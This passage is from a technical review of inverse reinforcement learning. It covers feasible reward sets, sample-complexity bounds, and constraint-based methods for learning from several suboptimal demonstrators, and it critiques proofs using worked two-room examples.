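The method estimates $r$, the distortions and the precisions together by maximum likelihood. The gradient for $r$ is the usual difference between observed and expected feature totals, weighted by $\beta_i$ and summed over demonstrators, so careful people count for more.

Suppose one person in the two rooms heads for B 90% of the time and another 60%. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL combines their pulls into a 75% average and infers a gap of 1.22. With separate precisions and no distortions, a single gap fits both people exactly if the first is 5.4 times as precise as the second. But the second person would produce the same pulls if they were just as careful as the first and cared less about B. The method resolves this by assuming that people want roughly the same thing.

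The distortions make the ambiguity worse, because the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero, with each person's whole reward counted as distortion. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large distortions. They prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards do too. Their paper does not guarantee a better estimate than ordinary IRL gives.

On a grid world with five simulated demonstrators per data set, IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those of maximum-entropy IRL across 121 combinations of precision and distortion. In one case, the demonstrators went too often to one corner of the grid. Ordinary IRL gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED removed most of the excess. The test favored IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators came from its own model.

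The other tests measure only the policy. They compare IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the algorithm it extends. With imprecise and distorted demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score on Lunar Lander, against 0.68 for IQ. On two Atari games, the researchers combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of skilled human players:

| Game and data | IQ | IRLEED |
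|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, agent only | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, agent and humans | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, agent only | 8092 | 8049 |
| Qbert, agent and humans | 8182 | 9336 |

On the combined data, IRLEED's average gain is 17% over IQ and 41% over the 2022 method. IRLEED learned something from the human recordings that IQ did not. But those recordings came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and timing from the simulator, so the estimated "skill" partly reflects the quality of the recording. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED did better than IQ with a mixture of one expert and two poor demonstrators, but training on the expert alone still worked better.

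### What constraints assume

Constraint-based methods replace the exponential formula with another assumption. Exact optimality is the least robust of the three models that Skalse and Abate studied, and the theorems on wrong discounts and dynamics apply to it too. Assuming a bound on the demonstrator's shortfall is more robust, because it limits the total reward lost to mistakes without specifying how the mistakes are distributed. A demonstrator who slips at a constant rate and a soft-optimal one satisfy the same bound if they lose the same amount of reward.

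That generality costs precision. The noisy demonstrator who starts in A spends 8.1 discounted steps in B, where the best policy for someone who prefers B spends 9. He therefore loses $0.9\,(r_B - r_A)$ if B is better, and $8.1\,(r_A - r_B)$ if A is better. If the observer declares that he loses at most $\delta$ in total, the constraints give

$$-\frac{\delta}{8.1} \;\le\; r_B - r_A \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{0.9}.$$

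With $\delta = 1$, the gap lies between −0.12 and 1.11. Most of this interval favours B, but it also includes indifference and a slight preference for A, and there is no basis for choosing one value within it. Doubling $\delta$ doubles both ends, so the declared bound sets the scale of the reward, as the temperature does in maximum-entropy IRL. A bound that is too small rules out the correct reward. If the real gap is 2.44, for example, he loses 2.20, which exceeds the declared bound of 1. The noise model gives a single number from the same recordings because it also treats the frequency of each mistake as evidence of how much reward it loses.

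## Estimating the feasible reward set from finite data

The constraints on the noisy demonstrator require exact knowledge of how the levers work and how often he pulls each one. An observer with recordings can only estimate both, and errors in the estimates cause errors in the set of feasible rewards. Since 2021, several theoretical papers have worked out how large those errors can be and how much data it takes to make them small. Nearly all of these papers assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, so a single pull of the wrong lever still implies that it is as good as the right one.

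### When two sets are close

Because the target is a set, the estimation error is usually measured by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets. This is the greatest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is typically the largest absolute difference between their corresponding entries.

In the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1, the feasible set for the perfect demonstrator is $r_B \ge r_A$. Suppose the observer misreads one pull and concludes that $r_A = r_B$. The estimated set lies inside the true one, so the distance from the estimated set to the true set is zero. But the true set contains the reward with $-1$ for A and 1 for B, and the nearest reward in the estimated set is zero for both. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1, half the largest possible value.

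Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) compare the two directions to recall and precision in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Without the recall direction, an estimate could omit the demonstrator's reward, and without the precision direction, the observer could return every possible reward.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) identifies the sources of this error. In the formula for a feasible reward, $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s') - c(s,a)$, only the dynamics $P$ and the set of actions the demonstrator takes, for which $c$ is zero, are estimated from data. For every reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it at $(s,a)$ by at most the sum of two terms. One is the cost $c(s,a)$, which arises only if the observer wrongly believes that the demonstrator takes $a$.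 The other is the error in the dynamics multiplied by the value function and by $\gamma$. If the "switch" lever in A sticks once in a hundred pulls and the observer misses this, the second term is $0.009$ times the difference in value between the rooms.

Small errors in the dynamics cause small errors in the set, as long as any bounded reward is allowed. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail once the observer restricts the rewards. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to one state slightly more often than to another, while the alternative action leads to each half the time. If the reward depends only on the state, he must weakly prefer the first state. An observer who estimates the probability of reaching that state as just below one half concludes the opposite, and the Hausdorff distance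 jumps to at least 1 however small the error was. A reward on state-action pairs could offset the error with a tiny bonus for the action itself. The same problem arises if rewards must stay the same over time, or if the demonstrated action must beat every alternative by a fixed margin. The state-only case is a particular difficulty because restricting the reward to states was what made it transferable.

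### How many samples

The 2021 paper gives the first sample bound for IRL as far as its authors know. It assumes a simulator that the observer can place in any state, a demonstrator who answers queries there, and a known target environment with discount $\gamma'$. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves accuracy $\epsilon$ in the Q-function with a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma')^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

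leaving out constants and logarithms. The observer has to visit each of the $|S||A|$ pairs, and halving the error takes four times the data, as with any average. A value function can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which magnifies every error in the dynamics. The error in the reward then accumulates over the target's horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma')$ steps. Both effects enter squared. For the two rooms with both discounts at 0.9, rewards up to 1 and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives 32,400 samples.

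The guarantee applies to one reference reward in each direction, which the user can choose freely. It also assumes that every reward feasible in the original environment stays feasible in the target. The rewired rooms violate this assumption, as the reward on levers showed. The bound therefore controls the error from limited data, but its assumption excludes the ambiguity that makes transfer hard.

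The 2023 paper asks for the whole set in Hausdorff distance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, over tasks of $H$ steps. It proves a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat on the hardest problems, of order

$$\frac{H^3\,|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + |S|\Big).$$

One factor of $H$ is there because the dynamics may differ at each step, and it disappears if they don't. The other two come from the size of the value function. The $\log(1/\delta)$ term comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$. The extra $|S|$ comes from recovering the whole feasible set. The estimated dynamics have to be accurate for every value function at once, since each belongs to some reward in the set, and a next-state distribution has about $|S|$ probabilities to estimate. Uniform sampling matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

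The lower bound has explicit constants, so it can be calculated for a given problem. For a problem the size of the 16-by-16 grid with five actions, a horizon of 50, dynamics that don't change over time, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 33 million samples, almost all of them due to the $|S|$ term. This figure is for an artificial worst case in which an action can lead to a large share of all states. A real grid, where each move leads to a few neighbours, should need far fewer samples.

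### Exploring without a simulator

Observers can rarely start an agent in any state they choose. Lindner and co-authors' algorithm, AceIRL, starts each episode at a fixed state and must act in the environment to reach the states it needs to learn about, receiving a recommended action from the demonstrator along the way. For every state-action pair, it keeps an upper bound on the error in the recovered reward, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. A simple version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans to collect as much of it as possible. The full version predicts how much the next batch of episodes would reduce the uncertainty and ignores policies that are clearly bad under the current estimate.

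Both versions need at most on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2|S||A|/\epsilon^2$ samples, which is also the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a simulator. The table shows how many samples each method needed to find a policy with regret below 0.4, on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst).

| Environment | Uniform, with simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
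| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random problems | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

Although the bounds are equal, there is a difference of about a factor of six in the first two rows, where reaching the informative states takes many steps. Planned exploration helps in those rows but makes little difference in the grid and the random problems. The simple version does worse than random exploration on the four paths.

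### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Often the observer has only *offline* data and can neither explore nor ask the demonstrator for more. Such data leave some transitions unseen, however much is collected. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reports a 2024 result that identifies the tightest subset and the tightest superset of the feasible set that can be learned from such data.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) give an algorithm for offline data in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* They label each feasible reward by its value function and its penalties for actions the expert doesn't take, then compare the true and estimated rewards that have the same label. This comparison is stricter than the Hausdorff distance, which matches each reward with the nearest one in the other set. They also show that the measure used by Lindner and co-authors can be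 zero for two problems whose reward sets are far apart, because it doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated dynamics.

The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state-action pair, with larger penalties where the recordings are sparse, so that with high probability no estimated reward exceeds the true one. Overestimated rewards would draw the planner to pairs with little data, whereas underestimated rewards there do little harm because the planner avoids those pairs. With the penalty, a policy that is optimal for the estimated reward is nearly optimal for the true reward with the same label, provided the two rewards agree on average along the path of some good policy, such as the demonstrator's.

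The number of recordings needed is of order $H^4|S|\,C^*\log\mathcal{N}/\epsilon^2$. The coefficient $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the evaluated policy's behavior. The factor $\log\mathcal{N}$ grows with the number of rewards the guarantee must hold for, and is at most about $|S|$. Apart from $\log\mathcal{N}$, the rate resembles that of ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and Zhao and co-authors conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

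That is fair for an observer with a short list of candidate rewards. For the full set, the upper bound again includes a factor of $|S|$, where their lower bound has the smaller of $|S|$ and $|A|$. The two bounds agree, up to powers of $H$, only when there are at least as many actions as states. On the 16-by-16 grid they differ by a factor of 51, ignoring powers of $H$.

Kim, Zhang and their co-authors object that such penalties make the estimated set non-convex, which rules out choosing a reward from it by linear programming. Their own program, the one built from counts in the recordings, keeps the set a polyhedron. Besides allowing a duality gap of up to $\epsilon_g$, it loosens the flow constraints, which might otherwise exclude the demonstrator's own occupancy measure. With $N$ recordings of length $H$, Kim and colleagues prove that under any reward in the set the demonstrator falls short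 of the best competing policy by at most about

$$\epsilon_g + (1+B)\,\gamma^H + B\sqrt{\frac{2|S||A|}{N}\log\frac2\delta},$$

plus a smaller term. The competitors are the policies that visit no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as he does.

In their experiments, $B$ is 100, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the recordings are 20 steps long, so the middle term alone is 36. No policy can fall short by more than 2 on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Recordings of 135 steps would reduce the middle term to 0.1, but with 10 states and 2 actions, reducing the last term to 0.1 as well would take about 120 million recordings.

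The competing policies must also avoid state-action pairs that the demonstrator never uses. The paper's definition admits policies that use these pairs by setting their ratio to zero there, but the proof doesn't work for them. For example, a perfect demonstrator in the two rooms uses only two of the four levers. The program then accepts a reward of −1 for those two levers and 0 for the unused ones, under which the demonstrator does worse than a policy that stays in A forever.

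The test problems had 10 states and 2 actions, worth 1.0 and 0.9, and the demonstrator picked the better action 52% of the time. With this demonstrator, exact constraints would allow only useless rewards, so the information has to come from the slack and from the objective, which favours the demonstrator over a random policy. The program's reward generally led to an optimal policy closer to the true one than a likelihood method's reward did. However, a third of the program's data came from the random policy.

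### Comparisons as further constraints

A linear program can easily take in other evidence. Suppose a person watches two trajectories and prefers the first. The total reward of a trajectory is a dot product of the reward with its discounted visit counts $\psi$, so the preference becomes one more inequality,

$$r\cdot(\psi_2 - \psi_1) \le \epsilon_r.$$

A negative $\epsilon_r$ requires a strict margin, which excludes the zero reward. Kim and co-authors require the reward to satisfy both these inequalities and those from the demonstrations, which improved the results in their tests. The comparisons helped more when people also said how strongly they preferred a trajectory.

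The paper claims to prove that a reward consistent with all $N_q$ comparisons will violate a new one with probability at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N_q)}$. For 1,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 4%. But the proof only works for a reward fixed before anyone sees the comparisons, and the user picks the reward afterwards to fit them. Suppose there are a million options and the comparisons cover 1,000 random pairs. A reward of 1 for each winner and 0 for everything else fits almost perfectly, but it gives both options in nearly every new pair the same reward, so it doesn't predict which one wins. A valid bound has to grow with the number of free entries in the reward.

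The usual alternative is to fit the reward by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one option grow exponentially with the difference in reward. Kim and colleagues construct a case where this fails. A person always prefers option 3 to option 2 and option 2 to option 1. The observer asks about 1 and 2 more than 40 times as often as about 2 and 3, and never about 1 and 3. The rewards must sum to zero and have a limited size. Under these limits, maximum likelihood widens the gap between 1 and 2, the pair compared most often, so much that it ranks option 2 first. The linear program also satisfies the few comparisons of 2 with 3, so it ranks option 3 first.

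The failure occurs only because of the limit on size. Without it, maximizing the likelihood would increase both gaps without bound and get the order right. The linear program's strength also makes it vulnerable to wrong answers. If the person gives one wrong answer about options 2 and 3, the two contradictory constraints force equal rewards when $\epsilon_r = 0$, and no reward satisfies them when $\epsilon_r$ is negative. The maximum-likelihood estimate would instead depend on how many times the person gave each answer. The linear program won the numerical comparison, but the simulated person in it never gave a wrong answer.

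### Large state spaces

These experiments used environments small enough to write down as tables. In 2021, Metelli and co-authors tested on a 3-by-3 grid, a six-state chain and small random problems. Their 2023 paper and the one by Zhao and co-authors contribute theorems. The environments were small partly because all the bounds grow with the number of states.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this growth by assuming structure. In a *linear MDP*, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, and the data needed depends on $d$ instead of $|S|$. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, even under this assumption, the number of queries needed to estimate the feasible set must grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even when the demonstrator is deterministic and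 the observer can query it in any state.

Suppose, for example, that a building has a million rooms, each with a left and a right lever. Each lever's reward is the same in every room, and neither lever affects where the agent goes next. If the demonstrator pulls left in every room, the left lever is at least as good as the right. If he pulls right in one room and left in all the others, the levers must be equally good under the exact constraints. An observer who has not seen what he does in that room can't tell which reward set is correct, and the features don't help, because the exception is in his behaviour.

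If the demonstrator's policy is known, an algorithm by Lazzati and co-authors needs on the order of $H^5d\,(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, with no dependence on $|S|$. But observers seldom know the policy across a large state space.

Their other remedy is to measure how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal for a reward and classify the reward as compatible if the shortfall is below a threshold, rather than requiring exact optimality. One odd pull in a million rooms then adds almost nothing to the shortfall, so the left-lever reward stays compatible. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores without using a reward, then classifies whichever rewards the user proposes. In linear MDPs, the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. In tabular problems, it needs on the order of $H^3|S||A|(|S|+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which they prove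 is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

In the worst case, IRL that judges every reward needs as much data as exploring well enough to plan for any reward named later, and more than solving for a single reward. Lazzati and colleagues add that no practical algorithm can list the infinitely many rewards in the feasible set. Inequalities can still describe the set in a tabular problem, as in the linear program, but CATY-IRL leaves the user to propose candidate rewards. The paper's contribution is theoretical, and linear MDPs with known features are still far simpler than controlling a robot from camera images.

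### From a set to one reward

An agent can train on only one reward at a time, and the choice of reward from the feasible set matters even when the set is exactly right. The 2021 paper compared several ways of choosing from the estimated set on random problems. Results from picking a reward at random improved with more data, but more slowly than those from maximising the margin or using maximum entropy.

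Kim and co-authors' rule favours the demonstrator over a poor policy, so the reward it selects depends on which poor policy the user names. With the perfect demonstrator in the two rooms, unlimited data and a poor policy that pulls levers at random, the program returns −1 for "switch" in A, 1 for "stay" in B and 0 for the unseen levers. If the poor policy instead stays in A forever, the program returns 1 for both "switch" in A and "stay" in B. Both rewards are consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour after A is rewired. An agent trained on the first goes to B, while an agent trained on the second stays in A and collects 1 per step for pulling the old "switch" lever.

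Lazzati and Metelli average the rewards in the feasible set instead of picking a comparison by hand. They derive formulas for this average, called the centroid, for exactly optimal, soft-optimal, and action-based demonstrators. The formulas for the last two apply when the demonstrator visits every state. The centroid depends only on the demonstrator's policy and the states visited, so the observer can compute it without a model of the dynamics. It can also be used to imitate the demonstrator in the original environment.

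The same property limits its use for transfer. The feasible rewards of the noisy demonstrator are $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a shaping term for each value function. If the value functions in the average are spread evenly around zero, the shaping terms cancel and leave $\alpha\log\pi$. This formula does not include the dynamics, so it does not capture that the demonstrator was heading for B, and an agent that optimizes it goes to the wrong room after the rewiring.

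Adding information is safer, and it can come from demonstrators known to be worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies an optimal demonstrator together with others whose shortfall has a known limit. In the two-room example, the optimal demonstrator rules out a preference for A, so the gap is at least 0. If the observer knows that the noisy demonstrator loses at most 1 in total, his behavior limits the gap to 1.11, as before. A second demonstrator who behaves exactly like the first adds no further constraint.

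Demonstrations under other dynamics shrink the set too. Villin and colleagues choose those dynamics by first cycling through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then choosing each further environment to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and having more environments to choose from doesn't by itself raise the number of demonstrations it requires.

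## Training neural networks with constraints as penalties

To be as practical as guided cost learning, the constraint-based approach must handle imperfect demonstrators and state spaces too large for a table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh, Vlassis and Zhang, May 2026) is the most complete attempt to do both. Its method uses several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal, and the observer must specify how much reward each might be losing.

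### One set from several demonstrators

A demonstrator's shortfall under a reward $r$ is the most that any policy can earn under $r$ minus what the demonstrator earns. If demonstrator $k$ has occupancy measure $d_k$ and declared suboptimality $\epsilon_k$, the joint feasible set contains every reward under which each demonstrator's shortfall is at most his own $\epsilon_k$. Rewards are again non-negative and sum to 1. The fixed scale matters here because a bound of 0.1 means nothing if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with unbounded rewards in which feasible rewards can make any policy's loss in a new environment arbitrarily large.

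The duality argument for a single optimal demonstrator carries over almost unchanged. A reward belongs to the set exactly when some function $v$ satisfies the Bellman inequalities and, in place of the zero duality gap,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad\text{for all } k.$$

The same $v$ works for all demonstrators, because the maximum return of any policy does not depend on the demonstrator. For a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, the linear program has 2,400 variables and 2,000 Bellman inequalities, plus one inequality per demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* had already used such bounds, but only alongside an optimal demonstrator.

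### The bound in the two rooms

Let the reward for each room lie between 0 and 1, and let $g = r_B - r_A$. The noisy demonstrator spends 81% of his discounted time in B, and the most he could spend there is 90%. His shortfall is therefore $0.09\,g$ if B is better and $0.81\,|g|$ if A is better. A declared bound of 0.1 on the shortfall allows any $g$ from −0.12 to 1, while a bound of 0.01 allows only −0.012 to 0.11.

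If the true gap is 1, he loses 0.09 and the tighter bound is false, but the program produces no warning. A flat reward satisfies every bound, so the observer gets a nearly flat reward.

A looser bound never excludes a slight preference for A. Adding a lower limit on the demonstrator's loss helps a little. *Reward Compatibility* defines a set in which this loss lies between two declared numbers. If the observer declares a loss between 0.05 and 0.1, the gap lies either between 0.56 and 1 or between −0.12 and −0.06. This excludes the flat reward but doesn't settle which room the demonstrator prefers, and a single linear program can't describe two separate intervals.

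Comparisons between demonstrators determine the sign of the gap $g$. Suppose another demonstrator heads for B only 60% of the time, and so spends 54% of his discounted time there, and the observer knows that the noisy demonstrator earns at least 0.05 more. Then $0.27\,g \ge 0.05$, so the gap is at least 0.19. Combined with the bound of 0.1, this puts the gap between 0.19 and 1. Combined with the bound of 0.01, no reward satisfies both constraints, so the observer learns that one of his declarations is wrong. Kim and colleagues allow such inequalities and prove that margins add up along a chain. If one person beats a second by 0.05 and the second beats a third by 0.05, the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.1 under every remaining reward.

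### Why the set shrinks, and when that helps

Adding a demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator declares a bound smaller than his largest shortfall under any reward in the current set.

Adding the 60% demonstrator to the noisy one, with a bound of 0.1 for both, cuts the upper end of the interval from 1 to 0.28, because the added demonstrator loses 0.36 under a gap of 1. If the true gap is 1, the new interval excludes it. With a correct bound of 0.36 for the added demonstrator, the interval would not change.

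The theory therefore needs a strong assumption about the bounds. Let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. Each declared bound must hold under every reward that makes $d^*$ optimal, not only the true one. In the two-room example, these rewards cover every gap from 0 to 1, so the noisy demonstrator needs a bound of at least 0.09 whatever the true gap is.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. If a reward is equal on all state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used and zero elsewhere, those demonstrators are all optimal for it, and a new demonstrator loses in proportion to the time he spends on new pairs. The set shrinks if that time, divided by the number of old pairs, exceeds his bound. This condition is hard to meet in practice. In the grid experiment described below, demonstrators start in a random cell, so even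 one of them uses at least 400 pairs. The ratio therefore can't exceed 0.0025, which is below the declared bound of 0.1.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure how far the set is from the one an optimal demonstrator would have produced. Their error is the largest amount by which $d^*$ falls short of optimal under any reward in the set. An error of zero means that every reward in the set makes $d^*$ optimal.

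Their closeness theorem bounds this error by

$$\min_{(d,\epsilon)} \;\sum_{s,a}\big|d(s,a)-d^*(s,a)\big| + \epsilon,$$

where $(d,\epsilon)$ ranges over the demonstrators and all weighted averages of them, with their bounds averaged in the same way. The proof is short. A reward in the set costs the averaged behaviour at most the averaged bound, and since no entry of the reward exceeds 1, moving from $d$ to $d^*$ changes the total by at most the distance between them.

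For the noisy demonstrator with a bound of 0.1, the distance between the room shares is 0.18, so the theorem limits the error to 0.28. The actual error is 0.11, which occurs at a gap of −0.12. Half the distance is enough because both occupancy measures sum to 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, and using it would lower the limit to 0.19.

Averaging mediocre demonstrators rarely approximates an expert. If the optimal policy is deterministic, its occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, and an average of points is close to a corner only if most of the weight is on points close to it.

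The coverage theorem is meant for demonstrators who each know a different part of the task. Take any wrong reward, meaning one under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires some demonstrator and some right reward, under which $d^*$ is optimal, such that:

- the demonstrator trails $d^*$ by at least as much under the wrong reward as under the right one, and
- his declared bound exceeds his shortfall under the right reward by at most $\delta$.

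If every wrong reward has such a pair, the error of the set is at most $\delta$. Under the wrong reward, the optimal demonstrator falls short by more than $\delta$, and the actual demonstrator trails the optimal one by at least $\epsilon_k - \delta$. The actual demonstrator's total shortfall therefore exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so his constraint excludes the wrong reward. For any positive $\delta$, a slightly stricter version of the condition needs only finitely many demonstrators, though the proof does not give the number.

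Kim and colleagues say this theorem requires coverage but no near-optimal demonstrator. The proof is correct, but that description is misleading when $\delta$ is small. Let $m$ be the most that $d^*$ could lose under any reward, let $r$ be a reward under which it loses $m$, and let $b$ be the smallest declared bound. Consider the mixture that gives $r$ weight $b$ and a constant reward the remaining weight. Nobody can lose more than 1 under any reward, so nobody loses more than $b$ under the mixture, and the mixture is therefore in the set. But $d^*$ loses $mb$ under it. An error as small as $\delta$ is therefore possible only if some demonstrator's declared bound is at most $\delta/m$, and if the bounds are true, that demonstrator earns nearly optimal reward.

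In the two rooms, $m$ is 0.9, so a bound of 0.1 means an error of at least 0.09, close to the actual 0.11. According to the paper's conclusion, sufficient coverage guarantees exact recovery, but this also requires a declared bound of zero, and therefore an optimal demonstrator. Even an optimal demonstrator may behave quite differently from $d^*$ if several policies are equally good.

### Where pooled likelihood fails

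Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy IRL can fail badly on data where the feasible set recovers the reward well. In their example, which has one decision and two actions, a good demonstrator takes the better action 90% of the time and has a declared bound of 0.1. Several bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a declared bound of 1.

A bound of 1 excludes no rewards, so the bad demonstrators have no effect on the linear program, however many there are. The good demonstrator limits the reward gap (the better action's reward minus the other's) to between −0.11 and 1. Maximum entropy instead pools everyone's choices. With a shared temperature of 1, two bad demonstrators are enough to lower the better action's share to 30%, and the inferred gap of $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$ wrongly favours the other action. Improving the good demonstrator doesn't remove this error.

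The proposition holds for any temperatures the observer fixes beforehand as a function of the declared bounds, provided there are enough bad demonstrators. The number needed depends on the temperatures. An observer who says that someone may lose everything would presumably give that person a very high temperature. With temperatures of 100 for the bad demonstrators and 0.2 for the good one, the paper's formula gives 927 as the number of bad demonstrators needed to force a gap of −0.5.

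The proposition does not cover methods that estimate each person's temperature, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's, but estimating the temperatures alone would not help in this example. The likelihood is higher if the person who always takes the worse action is perfectly rational and the good demonstrator chooses at random than if the roles are swapped, so a single bad demonstrator is enough to reverse the answer. The linear program succeeds because the observer has specified which demonstrators to trust, and a likelihood method could use the same information.

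A similar example uses T-REX, a 2019 method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. One demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two mostly take the second-best, and a fourth takes the worst. The only rankings given are that each of the first three beats the fourth. Because the second-best action appears in two of these wins and total reward is limited to 1, maximum likelihood gives all the reward to that action. The feasible set gives the right answer, but one of the declared bounds in this example is zero, which means the program is told that one demonstrator is perfect.

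### The loss, term by term

A robot or a language model has too many states for a linear program to list, and *Reward Compatibility* proves that allowing for suboptimal demonstrators does not make exact estimation of the reward set feasible when there are many states. This result has limited practical importance. With a permitted shortfall of 0.1, one odd choice among a million states moves one end of the reward set from −0.1 to −0.1000001, so an observer who can accept that difference doesn't need to find the odd state.

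Kim and colleagues therefore keep the program and replace its tables with two neural networks, one for the reward $r$, with outputs between 0 and 1, and one for the value function $v$. Using recorded data only, they minimise

$$-\sum_{s,a}\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k\hat d_k-\hat d_{\text{base}}\Big)r \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\text{sub}}}{K}\sum_k\rho\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0 v-\sum_{s,a}\hat d_k r-\epsilon_k\Big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bell}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-v(s)\big)\Big].$$

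Hats mark estimates from recordings, and $\rho(x)=\max(0,x)^2$ is zero while a constraint holds and grows with the square of a violation.

**The return gap.** This term lowers the loss as the demonstrators' average return rises above that of a clearly worse baseline policy. The same criterion was used to select one reward from the set in the 2024 linear program. In the two rooms, a random lever-puller spends 45% of his discounted time in B, so the term equals $-0.36\,g$ and favours the largest gap $g$ that the constraints allow. If the baseline were better than the demonstrator, the term would favour a preference for A.

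**The suboptimality penalty.** This term charges for any shortfall beyond the declared bound. The charge is soft, and how soft depends on $\lambda_{\text{sub}}$. Suppose that the Bellman inequalities hold exactly in the two rooms. For a positive gap the loss is

$$-0.36\,g + \lambda_{\text{sub}}\,\max(0,\;0.09\,g-\epsilon)^2,$$

and at its minimum the shortfall exceeds the bound by $2/\lambda_{\text{sub}}$, unless the gap reaches its limit of 1 first. At $\lambda_{\text{sub}}=1$, the value that Kim and colleagues use in their language-model test, it always does. The network returns a gap of 1 whether the observer declares 0.1, 0.01 or 0. For a bound of 0.01, the penalty has no effect until its weight exceeds 25, and keeping the excess down to 0.01 takes a weight of 200.

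Fixed weights are a more general problem in deep learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the level a constraint must meet, so finding the right one takes repeated training runs. They exempt classical penalties on violations, which include the squared hinge. But these penalties enforce a constraint only as their weight grows, and Kim and colleagues keep the weight in their loss fixed.

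Ramirez and colleagues recommend an adaptive multiplier, which rises while a constraint is violated and falls when there is slack. In their test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients met the target closely, while the adaptive multiplier did so at 15 of 20 step sizes. It added about 5% to the running time in that test and under 2% in a larger one. In the two-room example, a plain multiplier would probably oscillate because the loss is linear, so the best gap jumps from 1 to 0 as the multiplier passes 4. Ramirez and colleagues suggest damping the updates in such cases.

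**The Bellman penalty** keeps $v$ high enough to be a valid upper bound on what a policy can earn, but it covers only the state-action pairs in the recordings. An action that nobody took can have any reward the network extrapolates, as with the pouring cost in guided cost learning. Kim and colleagues propose an additional margin that makes such actions look worse. In the tabular program, any policy then loses at least the margin times its share of time on unseen pairs, minus the smallest declared bound. Imposing the margin on a neural network, however, requires knowing where the unseen actions lead, and the recordings don't show that.

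Random transitions also distort the penalty. In a large state space, each recorded action usually has only one recorded next state, so a single sample replaces the formula's average over next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 more or 1 less than average, and the Bellman inequality holds with equality. With $\gamma=0.9$, half of the samples show a violation of 0.9, and the average squared violation is 0.41 instead of zero. The likelihood-based offline method in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also squares a Bellman error, and fits an auxiliary function by regression to correct for this. The method needs no correction when transitions are deterministic, as in text generation.

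The same lecture note states an assumption about optimisation and proves that sufficiently wide networks satisfy it with high probability, as long as their parameters stay close to their initial values during training. Kim and colleagues treat convergence as out of scope. When $r$ and $v$ are stored as tables, their loss is jointly convex in both, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. That guarantee no longer holds when $r$ and $v$ are neural networks.

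### Learning an advantage instead

Kim and colleagues also give a version with a single network. The advantage $A(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)$ is never positive when $v$ is the optimal value function, and a demonstrator's shortfall is the negative of their average advantage. All three terms can therefore use $A$ directly, and the Bellman penalty then penalizes positive outputs.

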